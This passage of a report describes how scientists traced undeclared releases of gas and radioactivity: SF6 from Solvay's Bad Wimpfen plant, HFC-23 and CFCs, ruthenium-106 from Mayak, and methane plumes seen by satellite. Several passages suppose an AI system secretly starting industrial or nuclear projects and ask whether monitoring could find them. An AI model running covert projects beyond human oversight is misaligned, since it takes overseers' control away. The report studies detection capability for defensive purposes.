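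News reports often put the source's SF6 emissions at about 30 tonnes a year for 2020–2023. That fits the last three years, but the estimate for 2020 is 59 tonnes. Excluding data from the Taunus and Karlsruhe stations also affects the 2020 estimate more than any other year's, lowering it to 36 tonnes. Without data from any German station, the 2023 estimate is indistinguishable from zero, even though the source was still there.

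A separate group used a different inversion system, different weather data and fewer German measurements. It also found the hot spot, but estimated its emissions at only about 30 tonnes in 2020 and 17 tonnes in 2021. The main model reproduced only 45 percent of the pollution events at the Taunus Observatory even after the inversion had adjusted the emissions map, compared with 11 percent before. The evidence for a strong source in the region is therefore much better than the evidence for its exact size. But even 17 tonnes is about 300 times what Solvay reported for 2023.

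Other scientists had already identified southwestern Germany as the strongest SF6 source region in Europe, in inversions published from 2020 onward.

### Why the national total looked right

Countries report their SF6 emissions to the United Nations every year. Germany's bottom-up estimate attributed most of its emissions to old soundproof windows, which release the gas when dismantled or scrapped. Germany banned this use in 2006, but many of the windows were still in buildings. The estimate did not count production of the gas as a major source.

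If windows were the main source, emissions should roughly follow population, with more coming from Berlin or Hamburg than from the countryside around Heilbronn. The inversion showed a very different pattern, even though the national totals agreed well. For 2021, Germany reported 113 tonnes and the scientists estimated 118 ± 20, so anyone checking only the total would have concluded that the inventory was sound.

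Engel and Meixner suggest that the inventory may have overestimated the gas escaping from windows and left out the hot spot, so that the two errors roughly cancelled. Adding the hot spot's 32 tonnes to the 88 tonnes reported for 2022 gives 120 tonnes, compared with a measured total of 93 ± 19. For 2020 the same sum gives 191 tonnes, compared with 112 ± 26. If this explanation is right, more SF6 than expected is still in German windows and will escape later. Engel and Meixner are cautious about this conclusion because both kinds of estimate are uncertain and nobody knows exactly how many of the windows remain. *F-gases*, the German Environment Agency's summary of the study, also concludes that the inventory seems to have overestimated some sources for a long time.

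Solvay's own reports to Germany's industrial emissions register might have raised questions earlier. In most years between 2014 and 2022, the company reported emitting exactly 60 kilograms of SF6. According to a note, it measured the figure in the first year and calculated it after that. There are no figures for 2015 and 2020, possibly because the company put its emissions below the 50-kilogram reporting threshold. For 2024 it reported 310 kilograms, about a hundredth of the scientists' estimate for the preceding years.

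Hanno Böck, who wrote the Industry Decarbonization article, considers the repeated figure implausible even without the air measurements. He asked Solvay about it and got no answer. But strange entries can also be simple mistakes. The European data show an Icelandic aluminium plant emitting 60 tonnes of SF6 in 2011 and none in any other year, which Böck thinks is almost certainly a reporting error.

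### From a region to a factory

The scientists calculated the hot spot's emissions for a rectangle about 130 kilometres on each side that includes Stuttgart and Heilbronn. They could narrow the search to a single site because they knew of only one plant in Europe that produced and recycled SF6, and it was inside the rectangle. They pointed this out in their November 2025 paper without naming Solvay. In early December, the broadcaster ZDF and the magazine *Der Spiegel* named Solvay's plant as the likely source.

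The authorities had known about the measurements since 2023, when the scientists alerted them. Several meetings followed between the researchers, the company and the environment ministries of Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, the neighbouring state where the observatory stands. osna.fm's *Suspected Leak of Powerful Greenhouse Gas Detected in Southern Germany*, which relays the *Spiegel* and ZDF investigation, reports that Baden-Württemberg's ministry publicly questioned whether the study could tie the emissions to the plant. But according to the news aggregator Particle.news, the ministry itself ruled out other users of SF6 in the region in its answers. In *Massive Schwefelhexafluorid-Emissionen aus Bad Wimpfen gefährden das Klima* (2025), Umweltinstitut München, the campaign group behind an open letter to the state's environment minister, considered the plant almost certainly responsible and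 wrote that Hesse's ministry agreed.

The ministry was right about what the air data could prove on their own, but it soon had other evidence. In a statement the ministry published after the media reports, Susanne Bay, who heads the Stuttgart regional authority, said it was "almost beyond doubt" that the site had released drastically more SF6 than Solvay had reported. She based this on discussions with the company and the researchers, and on the work of an independent testing institute. Inspections of the site had also found releases that the authorities had not known about.

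In its first public response, Solvay said it had taken "all necessary, scientifically based measures" to assess and monitor the situation, but it neither confirmed a leak nor gave an amount. According to Particle.news' *Solvay Faces Criminal Complaint as Regulators Enforce SF6 Orders at Bad Wimpfen*, the company later said it had replaced valves, checked for leaks and adjusted its processes, while it challenged the authorities' orders in court.

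The source was unusually easy to identify, because there was only one obvious candidate and the authorities already knew who ran it. They still took more than two years to say publicly where the gas was coming from. A covert project started by an AI system would probably not appear on any list of known plants, so investigators would have to find the site without one.

### Orders, a test run and remaining leaks

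The regional authority ordered Solvay to cut its emissions below a set limit. A fact sheet from the environment ministry put them 86 percent lower in September 2025, though still above the limit. If emissions started at about 30 tonnes a year, roughly 4 tonnes a year remained, about 75 times what Solvay reported for 2023. Most of the reduction therefore came before the public knew about the problem.

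The ministry said the repairs were technically difficult because the gas was escaping from many points in a complex plant, and that it could not legally order a shutdown. German law lets authorities revoke a permit only for an immediate danger to human health or a serious immediate danger to the environment, but the harm from a greenhouse gas builds up over decades. According to Clean Energy Wire, ZDF reported that the environment minister, Thekla Walker, was still considering an immediate halt.

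Germany also had no emission limit specific to SF6, only a combined limit for a group of fluorinated gases. Table.Media's *SF₆* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the country was debating binding limits and transparency requirements for the gas for the first time.

Much of the political dispute was about how long the authorities had kept quiet. The state parliament's environment committee held a special public session on 20 January 2026, with Engel as an expert witness. The agenda, Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einladung 41. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klima und Energiewirtschaft* (2026), includes a motion whose title accuses the ministry of months of silence. Walker defended the delay by citing the legal risk of naming a company without validated proof, but accepted that officials should have acted faster. Walker also said specialists who could take measurements at the site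 had been hard to find.

Particle.news' *Stuttgart Prosecutors Open Probe Into Suspected SF6 Emissions From Bad Wimpfen Plant* gives this account of the hearing and also reports that Stuttgart's public prosecutor was examining suspected air pollution and breaches of supervisory duties, with no named suspect. The case followed a criminal complaint by the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe. The state and Solvay had also agreed on a five-month test run, lasting until mid-May 2026. Solvay had to take its own measurements, allow frequent measurements by outsiders, and limit how often it started up and shut down the plant, and it faced penalties of up to €100,000. Early readings showed lower emissions but not full compliance under all operating conditions.

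In September 2026, Spiegelsberger reported for Umweltinstitut München that the state had taken action but the leaks were still not completely closed (*Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, 2026). This was six years after the first unusual readings at the Taunus Observatory.

### A gas that Germany had not measured

The same project began Germany's first measurements of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), a greenhouse gas used in the semiconductor industry. Over a century, a kilogram of NF3 causes roughly two-thirds as much warming as a kilogram of SF6.

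NF3 is difficult to measure because the air contains so little of it and its boiling point of −129 °C makes it hard to trap. Carbon dioxide can interfere with the measurement, and some of the NF3 can be lost in the column that separates it from other gases. Chemists solved these problems about a decade before the Taunus Observatory began measuring NF3, by redesigning an automatic instrument called Medusa and changing the column. The observatory installed a Medusa in early 2023 and took its first NF3 reading on 5 February.

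The background concentration of NF3 rose from 3.3 ppt that month to about 4.0 ppt in February 2025. NF3 lasts for more than 500 years and spreads around the world, so the rise is not evidence of German emissions. The observatory recorded only three spikes from nearby sources, in May 2023, January 2024 and March 2025. They were up to about 0.5 ppt, and the air had come from no consistent direction. Engel and Meixner concluded that sources within the station's reach were quite small, but they had too few spikes to estimate the emissions.

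This is useful negative evidence, but only for the area upwind of the observatory and only since 2023. Other measurements suggest that much of the world's NF3 emissions come from Asia. By one estimate, China emitted 1.41 Gg in 2021, up from 0.95 Gg in 2017. Few stations measure the gas, so much less is known about its sources than about those of SF6.

### By-products and raw materials

Larger mismatches have come from chemical by-products. HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, forms when factories make HCFC-22, the refrigerant that helped scientists link CFC-11 to eastern Asia. Factories can capture and destroy the HFC-23. China and India, which made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began ambitious programmes to do this in 2015.

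In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Air measurements showed that emissions had risen instead, reaching a record 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018. Stanley and colleagues thought it likely that either factories had destroyed less HFC-23 than countries reported, or someone was making a substantial amount of HCFC-22 without declaring it. A global total cannot show whether the emissions came from licensed plants with faulty incinerators or from hidden plants, which would be much closer to the covert projects that monitoring might need to find.

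The mismatch continued after an international rule requiring countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible took effect in 2020. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that emissions peaked at 17.3 ± 0.8 Gg in 2019 and fell to 14.0 ± 0.9 Gg by 2023, which was about five times the amount countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China were also well above the reported figures. Sources unrelated to HCFC-22 could explain only a small part of the difference, though the size of that part is uncertain.

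Emissions of some CFCs also rose in the decade after the 2010 ban. *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Western, Vollmer and colleagues, 2023) studied five little-known CFCs. Weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys compared with CFC-11, the five gases' combined emissions rose from 1.6 ± 0.2 Gg in 2010 to 4.2 ± 0.4 Gg in 2020. If the increase stopped there, it would have little effect on the recovery of the ozone layer.

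At least some of these emissions may be legal. The Montreal Protocol still allows factories to make CFCs as feedstock, a raw material for other chemicals, because little of it should reach the air. But some can leak, and unwanted CFCs can form during production. Western and colleagues think that three of the five gases, CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115, probably escape during the manufacture of hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs in many products. An inspector who traced one of these gases to a factory might therefore find a leak at a plant allowed to make it.

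This makes an unexplained gas weaker evidence of a secret project. Faulty accounting or poor control at permitted plants could explain much of the missing gas in the cases above, and investigators looking for an AI-run project would have to rule out the same causes. Sometimes they may not have enough evidence to do so. For example, the sources of the other two gases in the study, CFC-13 and CFC-112a, remained uncertain even though scientists could measure their emissions rising.

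## How airborne radioactivity has revealed undeclared releases

Some radioactive substances have far fewer possible sources than an industrial gas, which may come from old refrigerators or a leak at a licensed factory. Ruthenium-106, for example, forms only when heavy atoms such as uranium split, so its presence in the air points to nuclear material or a nuclear explosion. In autumn 2017 it appeared across most of Europe, and no country admitted releasing it.

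### Almost no background

Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms have different masses. Each radioactive isotope has a fixed half-life, the time it takes half of its atoms to decay. The becquerel (Bq), the unit of radioactivity, is one decay per second.

*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser et al., 2019) reports that European laboratories can typically detect radioactivity as low as 0.1 to 10 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air. Ruthenium-106 has a half-life of 372 days, so a millionth of a becquerel of it is about 46 atoms. For comparison, one part per trillion of CFC-11 is about 25 trillion molecules per cubic metre.

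Laboratories achieve this by filtering a lot of air and counting decays. A large sampler drawing 700 cubic metres an hour filters about 118,000 cubic metres in a week. If the air contains a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre, one atom on the filter decays every eight or nine seconds on average. A detector records the resulting gamma rays, whose energies identify the isotope.

The signal also has almost no background to be confused with. Before 2017, nobody had detected ruthenium-106 in the global atmosphere since the Chernobyl accident, so any reading was abnormal. Scientists studying CFC-11, by contrast, had to recognise a change of about 0.2 percent a year against a large background.

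Radioactive xenon is an important exception, because civilian nuclear facilities release it in normal operation. The background level varies widely by place and from day to day. The test-ban treaty organisation described below has been studying this background since 2008, because analysts need to know what is normal before they can recognise xenon from an explosion.

### What the mixture reveals

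The mix of isotopes also helps identify the source. A damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances, including iodine and caesium, so ruthenium alone suggests a different kind of source.

Two isotopes of the same element can serve as a clock. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of only 39 days, so it disappears much faster than ruthenium-106. The ratio of their activities halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor:

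ratio now = starting ratio × (½)^(days ÷ 44).

Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 starts at 2. It would take about 565 days to fall to 0.00027, the average that Masson and colleagues report for 2017. Using more realistic starting ratios for several types of reactor, they estimated an age of 530 to 590 days. The estimate assumes ordinary power-station fuel at the end of its useful life. Fuel that had spent less time in a reactor would look younger than it was.

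### Who samples the air

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would outlaw all nuclear explosions. It has been open for signature since 1996 but is not yet in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 73 of 80 planned radionuclide stations as certified at the end of 2025, along with 26 of 40 planned systems for measuring radioactive xenon.

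A certified station has met the technical requirements but may still break down. In 2025 the organisation made urgent purchases for at least ten radionuclide stations that were out of action or at risk of it.

Each station pumps air through a filter for 24 hours. The filter then rests for 24 hours so that short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and spends a third day in the detector. Moring (2021), in *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*, puts the total delay at 72 hours, although the station sends partial results every two hours during the measurement. Software in Vienna analyses the data before human analysts review them. Governments that have signed the treaty can see the results, but outside researchers have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

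European countries also have their own networks, which many strengthened after Chernobyl. Most stations change their filters weekly, though some near nuclear plants do so daily. Laboratories in 22 countries share unusual findings through an informal group called the Ring of Five, after the five countries that founded it in the 1980s.

Weekly sampling makes a short event harder to interpret. IRSN (2018), the French radiation protection institute, gives the example of two stations that each draw 100 cubic metres of air an hour while contaminated air passes for one day. Both filters collect 100 Bq. A filter removed after that day gives a concentration of 42 millibecquerels (mBq) per cubic metre, but one removed after a week gives about 6 mBq because its sample also includes six days of clean air.

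### Ruthenium over Europe

On Monday 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in Milan. Most European laboratories change their filters on Mondays, so others had fresh samples to check. Reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day.

Masson and colleagues compiled more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 fallout measurements from about 330 locations. Most stations outside the far west of Europe detected the isotope, and IRSN counted detections in 31 countries. Treaty stations found tiny amounts as far away as Florida and Mongolia.

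The highest European reading was 176 ± 18 mBq per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September. This was harmless, since IRSN calculated that an adult would have to breathe air with more than five times that concentration for a year to receive half the annual dose limit for the public.

The total release was about 250 trillion becquerels, which is only about two grams of ruthenium-106. By comparison, the unreported SF6 emissions in southern Germany were about 30 tonnes a year.

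The evidence counted against two innocent explanations, medical sources and a satellite. Doctors use ruthenium-106 to treat eye tumours, but each source typically contains less than 10 million becquerels, so the release would have required at least 25 million of them. Russian officials suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere, but that should have produced higher concentrations on mountains. On 2 October, the Austrian station on Sonnblick, at 3,105 metres, recorded 0.17 mBq per cubic metre, while Klagenfurt, far below, recorded 4.9. Space organisations also reported no missing satellite.

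### Following the cloud back to the Urals

Some of the best evidence about where the cloud came from was in Romania, which has several dozen stations whose filters covered periods of hours instead of a week. Stations in the east detected ruthenium on 29 September. The front then moved west, and the cloud had gone by 4 October. The cloud was wide enough to reach many stations at once, which implied that it had travelled a long way.

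IRSN used an inversion to search for the source. It divided a map stretching from the Atlantic to beyond the Urals into a grid of 720 possible release points. For each point, a computer estimated the daily releases that would best fit 368 measurements from 161 stations, then calculated the share of predicted concentrations that were within a factor of two of the measured ones. That share was above 40 percent for points between the Volga and the Urals, about 30 percent near the border between Russia and Ukraine, and below 20 percent towards western Europe. Stations that had found no ruthenium also helped by ruling out routes the cloud might otherwise have taken.

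Even the best points fit only roughly, but the contrast with western Europe was clear. IRSN said in *Detection of ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2017) that it could not specify the exact location with the available data. A separate inversion, *Source estimation of an unexpected release of Ruthenium-106 in 2017*, used 473 measurements and also pointed to the southern Urals.

As with Solvay's plant in Germany, scientists could narrow the source from a region to a site because they knew which facilities were there. The southern Urals contain Mayak, a very large nuclear complex that reprocesses used reactor fuel. Mayak fitted the observations better than any other nuclear plant in the region, according to *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*.

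Masson and colleagues traced the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September back to the area around Mayak on 25–26 September, though only two of the paths they calculated for that day passed very close to it. Most of the highest fallout measurements also came from within 20 kilometres of the complex. They caution that these measurements are not conclusive, since people monitor the area around a nuclear site more closely than other places.

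The age of the ruthenium was another clue, because it came from fuel that had been reprocessed sooner than usual. Mayak had an order for a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which could explain the use of such young fuel. It cancelled the order shortly after the release. Masson and colleagues found nothing to refute a connection between the order and the release, but they did not prove one.

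Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested whether the material had a military origin. They measured ruthenium's stable isotopes, which do not change with age, on a filter from Vienna. Four filters from other periods contained natural ruthenium, but the ratios on the 2017 filter differed from natural ones by tens of percent. The 2017 ratios matched used fuel from a Russian-designed type of power reactor, not the production of plutonium for weapons. The result depends on a single contaminated filter. Many countries use reactors of this type, but very few have reprocessing plants.

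### A source that nobody has admitted

On 7 October, the IAEA asked its 43 European member states whether they knew of a source, and none did. Two days later, the regional authorities around Mayak ruled out a release from their territory. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, which owns Mayak, said there had been no incidents at any of its sites.

Russia's own weather service had some of the earliest evidence. Its samples contained ruthenium that had fallen at Argayash, near Mayak, on 25–26 September, a week before the alert from Milan. The service announced its findings on 21 November, and Mayak immediately denied being the source.

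The main Russian counterargument was that a release from Mayak should have left far more ruthenium in the surrounding soil. The objection is reasonable, and the published soil data do not settle it. A French campaign group took eight soil samples in December 2017, all at least about 16 kilometres from the complex, and only one suggested unusual contamination, but the cloud may have passed between the sampling points. Measurements at the site could have helped, but ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, received no positive answer when it asked about making them.

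A Russian-led commission with foreign experts met in January and April 2018 without agreeing on a source. The main dates were:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Most of the release | 26 September 2017 (estimated) |
| First alert between European laboratories | 2 October 2017 |
| German authorities name the southern Urals as the most likely region | 8 October 2017 |
| IRSN says that work at Mayak should be investigated | January 2018 |
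| Masson and colleagues name Mayak as a likely candidate | 26 July 2019 |
| A country accepts responsibility | Had not happened by June 2020 |

Detection took about six days, and finding the source region took less than two weeks. There is strong evidence that the release came from the southern Urals, and good but circumstantial evidence that Mayak was the source.

### The alarm at Forsmark

A much larger release had been discovered in a similar way in 1986, but by accident. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation check at the entrance to Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power plant stopped workers arriving for their shifts. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) reports that there was also radioactivity on cars, on the ground and in puddles.

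The managers first suspected a leak at their own plant. They sent away about 800 people, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, before high readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland showed that the contamination was much more widespread. The reactor at Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had exploded two days earlier.

Time reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At nine that evening, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement admitting an accident at Chernobyl. The Forsmark detectors that raised the alarm were there to check people for contamination from the plant itself, not to watch for foreign accidents.

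### What stays out of the air

Even a clear detection may not lead to a source. In summer 2020, Sweden and Finland reported traces of several radioactive isotopes, mostly around a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre or less. The IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020) records that none of the countries that had replied knew of an event on its territory that might explain them.

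More fundamentally, these stations can detect only what escapes and reaches them on the wind. The treaty network also has instruments that record vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, partly because an underground explosion may release little radioactivity. The filters probably revealed an accident at Mayak, a plant whose existence was already publicly known. Reprocessing plants had operated for decades without producing a cloud of ruthenium-106 across Europe, so a lack of readings is weak evidence that no reprocessing is taking place.

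If an AI system started a nuclear project, a serious leak might likewise expose it within days, but clean filters presumably would not rule it out. A project without nuclear material would give these networks nothing to detect, and investigators would need other evidence, such as satellite images of construction.

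## How satellites observe industrial plumes, heat and construction

Satellites pass over almost every place on Earth, including countries that admit no inspectors and have no air samplers or other monitoring stations. Their instruments record light, heat radiation or radio echoes. Analysts infer everything else from these measurements, such as how much gas a plant emits or whether someone has started to build.

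The main kinds of observation differ in how often they cover a place and what interferes with them. The figures below are typical of public satellites.

| Observation | What the instrument records | What analysts infer | Coverage | What interferes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas spectra | Light weakened at certain wavelengths | Amount of a gas above each spot | Daily at several kilometres' detail, irregular at about 30 metres | Cloud, smoke, snow, water |
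| Thermal infrared | Heat radiation | Surface temperature, flames | Daily at several hundred metres, every 8 days at 100 metres | Cloud, surfaces warmed by the sun |
| Optical images | Reflected sunlight | Buildings, roads, cleared land | About every 5 days at 10 metres | Cloud, darkness, shadow |
| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's own radio pulses | New structures, disturbed ground | Every 6 to 12 days at about 20 metres | Steep slopes, growing plants, wet soil |

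### Reading a gas from missing light

Each gas absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths. Sunlight travels down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite, where a spectrometer splits it by wavelength. Analysts then compare the result with the light that would have arrived without the gas. At a single wavelength,

light received = light expected × e^(−σN).

N is the number of gas molecules per square centimetre in the light's path, and σ (sigma), which chemists measure in the laboratory, is how strongly each molecule absorbs light at that wavelength. If the light is 2 percent weaker than expected, σN is about 0.02. Twice as much gas would weaken the light by about 4 percent. N is a total for the whole column of air, so it does not show how high the gas is.

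Sulfur dioxide absorbs ultraviolet light, and methane absorbs infrared light just beyond the visible range. Ammonia absorbs heat radiation that the Earth emits, so satellites can also measure it at night. Using many wavelengths makes faint signals easier to separate from everything else that weakens the light. Krueger (2016), reviewing a catalogue of sulfur dioxide sources, noted that satellites had measured large volcanic clouds for over 35 years with only a few wavelengths. Detecting industrial sulfur dioxide near the ground required newer instruments that record the full spectrum.

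Methane is harder to detect offshore and in mountainous, snowy, icy, overcast or high-latitude regions, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency's guidance for governments. Water and snow, for example, reflect little of the infrared light that methane absorbs.

### From a plume to an emission rate

A spectrum gives an amount of gas, whereas an emission rate is an amount per hour. The wind connects the two. In a steady wind, gas from a leak stretches out into a plume, and a faster wind spreads each hour's gas over a greater distance:

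emission rate = extra gas per kilometre of plume × wind speed.

If a plume contains half a tonne of extra methane per kilometre of its length and the wind blows at 10 kilometres an hour, the source emits 5 tonnes an hour. If the wind is actually blowing at 13 kilometres an hour, the source emits 6.5 tonnes an hour. Few gas wells have a wind gauge, so analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, and any error in that speed causes the same percentage error in the emissions estimate.

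Pandey, Gautam and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite observations reveal extreme methane leakage from a natural gas well blowout*, estimated that a gas well that blew out in Ohio in February 2018 released 120 ± 32 tonnes of methane an hour. In a wind of 18 kilometres an hour, a leak of that size would add about 6.7 tonnes of methane to each kilometre of plume. The blowout lasted 20 days. If the rate was constant, the total was about 58,000 tonnes, with an error range of 42,000 to 73,000, but the flow from a damaged well can change from day to day.

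Authorities in Ohio already knew about the accident, so the satellite only added an estimate of its size. Finding unlisted sources is a different task, and the first global searches for them used other gases.

### Sources that the inventories lacked

Sulfur dioxide comes from burning coal and oil, from smelting metal and from volcanoes. It lasts only briefly in the air, so high concentrations stay close to the source. But wind spreads the gas, and a strong source can hide a weaker one nearby.

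In *Space-based detection of missing sulfur dioxide sources of global air pollution* (2016), McLinden, Fioletov and colleagues treated every point on a fine global grid as a possible source. For each point, they took several years of measurements from OMI, an instrument on a NASA satellite, and rotated them around the point so that all the winds lined up. If there is a source at that point, the air downwind contains more sulfur dioxide on average than the air upwind. They tested the method on the eastern United States, where the power plants are well documented. It located virtually every source emitting more than 40 Gg a year to within about 10 kilometres. It also detected the small volcano Stromboli despite the much larger plume from Etna.

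McLinden and colleagues confirmed 481 sites worldwide, 75 of them volcanoes. Of the other 406, 340 had significant emissions in 2008, the year they used for comparison. Of those 340, 39 sources, or about one in nine, appeared in none of three leading inventories. Fourteen of the 39 were in the Middle East, and 12 of those were oil and gas industry sources.

Together the 39 missing sources emitted about 7,000 Gg of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly 6 percent of all emissions from human activity. The method captures only about half of all human emissions, because many plants are below its detection limit. If a similar share of the smaller plants was also missing, the inventories could have omitted up to 12 percent of human emissions.

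McLinden and colleagues counted a source as missing if the inventory makers did not know about it, knew about it but had no figure for it, had a figure that was far too low, or had put it in the wrong place. The 39 sources were therefore less secret than NASA's description, "previously unreported", suggests. A large refinery on the Persian Gulf, for example, is not a covert project. The survey shows that large, permanent, visible plants can be absent from the best lists available, and that noticing them took years of averaged data.

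Satellite data also revealed errors in national emissions totals. Mexico's reported emissions fell by 60 percent between 2005 and 2011, while the satellite data showed a slight increase.

In *Industrial and agricultural ammonia point sources exposed* (2018), Van Damme, Clarisse and colleagues searched for ammonia in a similar way. They averaged almost a decade of daily measurements from IASI, an infrared instrument on European weather satellites, and found 248 hotspots less than 50 kilometres across. All but one came from farming or industry. A leading inventory underestimated emissions from two-thirds of the hotspots by a factor of ten or more, and many hotspots were in the wrong place or missing from it.

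Both surveys are now out of date. In 2019 the ammonia group used the same method of rotating measurements to align the wind, and its catalogue more than doubled to over 500 sources. For sulfur dioxide, the second version of a global catalogue by Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2023) added data from newer instruments, including TROPOMI, on a European satellite since 2017. It lists 759 sources, some of which emit only about 10 Gg a year, a quarter of the limit in the 2016 survey.

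### Wide views and close ones

An instrument that covers the whole Earth every day can only do so at coarse resolution. For methane, each TROPOMI measurement covers an area of about 5.5 by 7 kilometres, which could contain a town and several factories. High-resolution satellites divide the same area into more than 40,000 pixels, each about 30 metres across. But the most sensitive of them, such as Germany's EnMAP, record only a narrow strip of ground at a time, so their operators have to choose where to point them.

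The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses both wide-area and high-resolution satellite instruments in its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions* calls the approach "tip-and-cue". A wide-area instrument provides the tip, which may be a region where methane is persistently high or a single very large plume, typically more than 10 tonnes an hour. Analysts then search recent high-resolution images of the region, or request new ones, until they can locate the facility.

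Other satellites cover some of what these two types miss. Europe's Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites routinely photograph all land in fine detail, but they are less sensitive to methane, so analysts use them to monitor known sources. Some weather satellites stay over one side of the Earth and record it almost continuously. They detect only the largest plumes, but they can sometimes show when a release began and ended.

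MARS uses 35 satellites, 17 of them for sending alerts and the rest for historical records. Because it draws on so many, the system could continue when one satellite, MethaneSAT, stopped working in 2025. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that some of the archives go back to 1982. These partly make up for slow detection, because once analysts have found a site, they can look through old images to see how long it has been emitting.

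The weak point of tip-and-cue is the initial tip. A satellite with 30-metre pixels is very good at confirming a suspicion about a particular place, but someone has to suspect that place first. Wide-area instruments often provide the tip for methane, but if a project emitted none of the gases they measure, the tip would have to come from another source.

### How the UN issues a methane alert

An AI model first searches each new image for shapes that look like methane plumes. At least two specialists then check every candidate for cloud, smoke or bright ground that might have caused a false detection, and consider whether the plume fits the wind direction and the site's history. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that the software lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and that it flagged 80 to 85 percent of confirmed detections before a person looked at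 them.

Next, analysts compare the plume's position with ordinary images and with databases of oil and gas facilities and their owners. They email the government the coordinates, the time, the estimated emission rate, the likely operator and pictures of the plume, usually between 24 hours and seven days after the satellite passed over. Operators that belong to UNEP's partnership of oil and gas companies also get a copy. Thirty days later, UNEP publishes the data and whether anyone has replied.

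A week is extremely fast compared with the CFC-11 case. The comparison slightly overstates the system's speed, because the week is counted from when the satellite records the plume, not from when the leak begins. One leak in Algeria had been going on for decades before an alert led to its repair.

The IEA tells officials that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong", and that if an engineer visits the site and finds nothing, the leak may have been brief. It is less sure that alerts name the right operator, so it advises officials to confirm the name and, if the company denies that the site is its own, to contact others nearby.

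### Five thousand alerts and 46 repairs

In June 2026, UNEP (2026) announced that it had issued more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries. Only 13 percent received a response, up from 1 percent in late 2024 and about 12 percent in 2025.

A response means only that somebody investigated and sent information back. Confirmed repairs are much rarer. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that UNEP had confirmed repairs at 46 major sources in 13 countries as of November 2026.

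The ratio of 46 repairs to 5,000 alerts, less than 1 percent, does not fairly measure the alerts' success. It may be too low because several alerts can concern the same source, particularly from before 2025, when UNEP sent a separate one for each plume. Some leaks also stop by themselves, and a company might repair one without telling anybody. The ratio may also be too high because UNEP counts cases that its alerts "facilitated or verified", so some of those repairs might have happened anyway.

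The response rate is much higher where a government has named a person or office to receive the alerts. In those countries, nearly a third of sources get a response, and the rate is close to 100 percent in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen. In the 14 countries that have received alerts without naming anyone, the rate is 2 percent. The IEA sees this difference as a clear effect of naming a contact. Some of it probably is, but a government that cares about methane is also more likely to name a contact.

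UNEP now wants countries to answer 80 percent of alerts by 2030, a level only ten had reached by June. The IEA's guidance suggests completing the whole response within 30 days for the most urgent cases and 90 days for the least urgent, timelines it describes as ambitious.

After an alert in Neuquén, a province of Argentina, officials inspected the site and found that the operator had been releasing gas without burning it, which contradicted its initial reports. This case comes closer than the others to detecting something an operator had not admitted. In Nigeria, investigators followed up an alert about a leaking wellhead and found vandalism and interference by outsiders.

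Elsewhere, most of the causes were mundane. Strong winds blew out a flare in Libya for about four hours, and a worn pipeline in Turkmenistan leaked on and off for almost a year before the state gas company repaired it.

Eighty-seven percent of alerts go unanswered, even though they are free, come with coordinates and often concern gas that the company could sell. How far this applies to a covert project run by an AI system is guesswork. A government might react much faster to an unexplained factory than to a leaking valve. But MARS, like the search for the German SF6 source, relies on lists of known facilities and their owners.

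### Why fluorinated gases still depend on ground stations

Satellites can trace methane, sulfur dioxide and ammonia to individual sites. They can also trace nitrogen dioxide to large sites that burn fuel, and carbon dioxide to some of the biggest power plants. They cannot do this for CFC-11, SF6 or the other fluorinated gases whose measurement revealed undeclared emissions in China and Germany.

The main reason is that these gases are so scarce. The air contains about 1.9 million parts per trillion (ppt) of methane, so a plume that raises the total above a site by 1 percent adds the equivalent of 19,000 ppt through the whole column. CFC-11 makes up only a little over 200 ppt. Suppose the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere contains an extra 10 ppt of CFC-11, which a station such as Gosan would measure easily. That layer holds about a ninth of all the air, so the column average rises by only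 about 1 ppt.

Fluorinated gases absorb strongly, which is why they warm the climate so much, but they do so mostly in the thermal infrared, where satellites have trouble measuring the lowest layer of air. Gas near the ground is at almost the same temperature as the ground, so it emits nearly as much heat radiation as it absorbs and barely changes the spectrum the satellite measures. Water vapour also absorbs at many of the same wavelengths.

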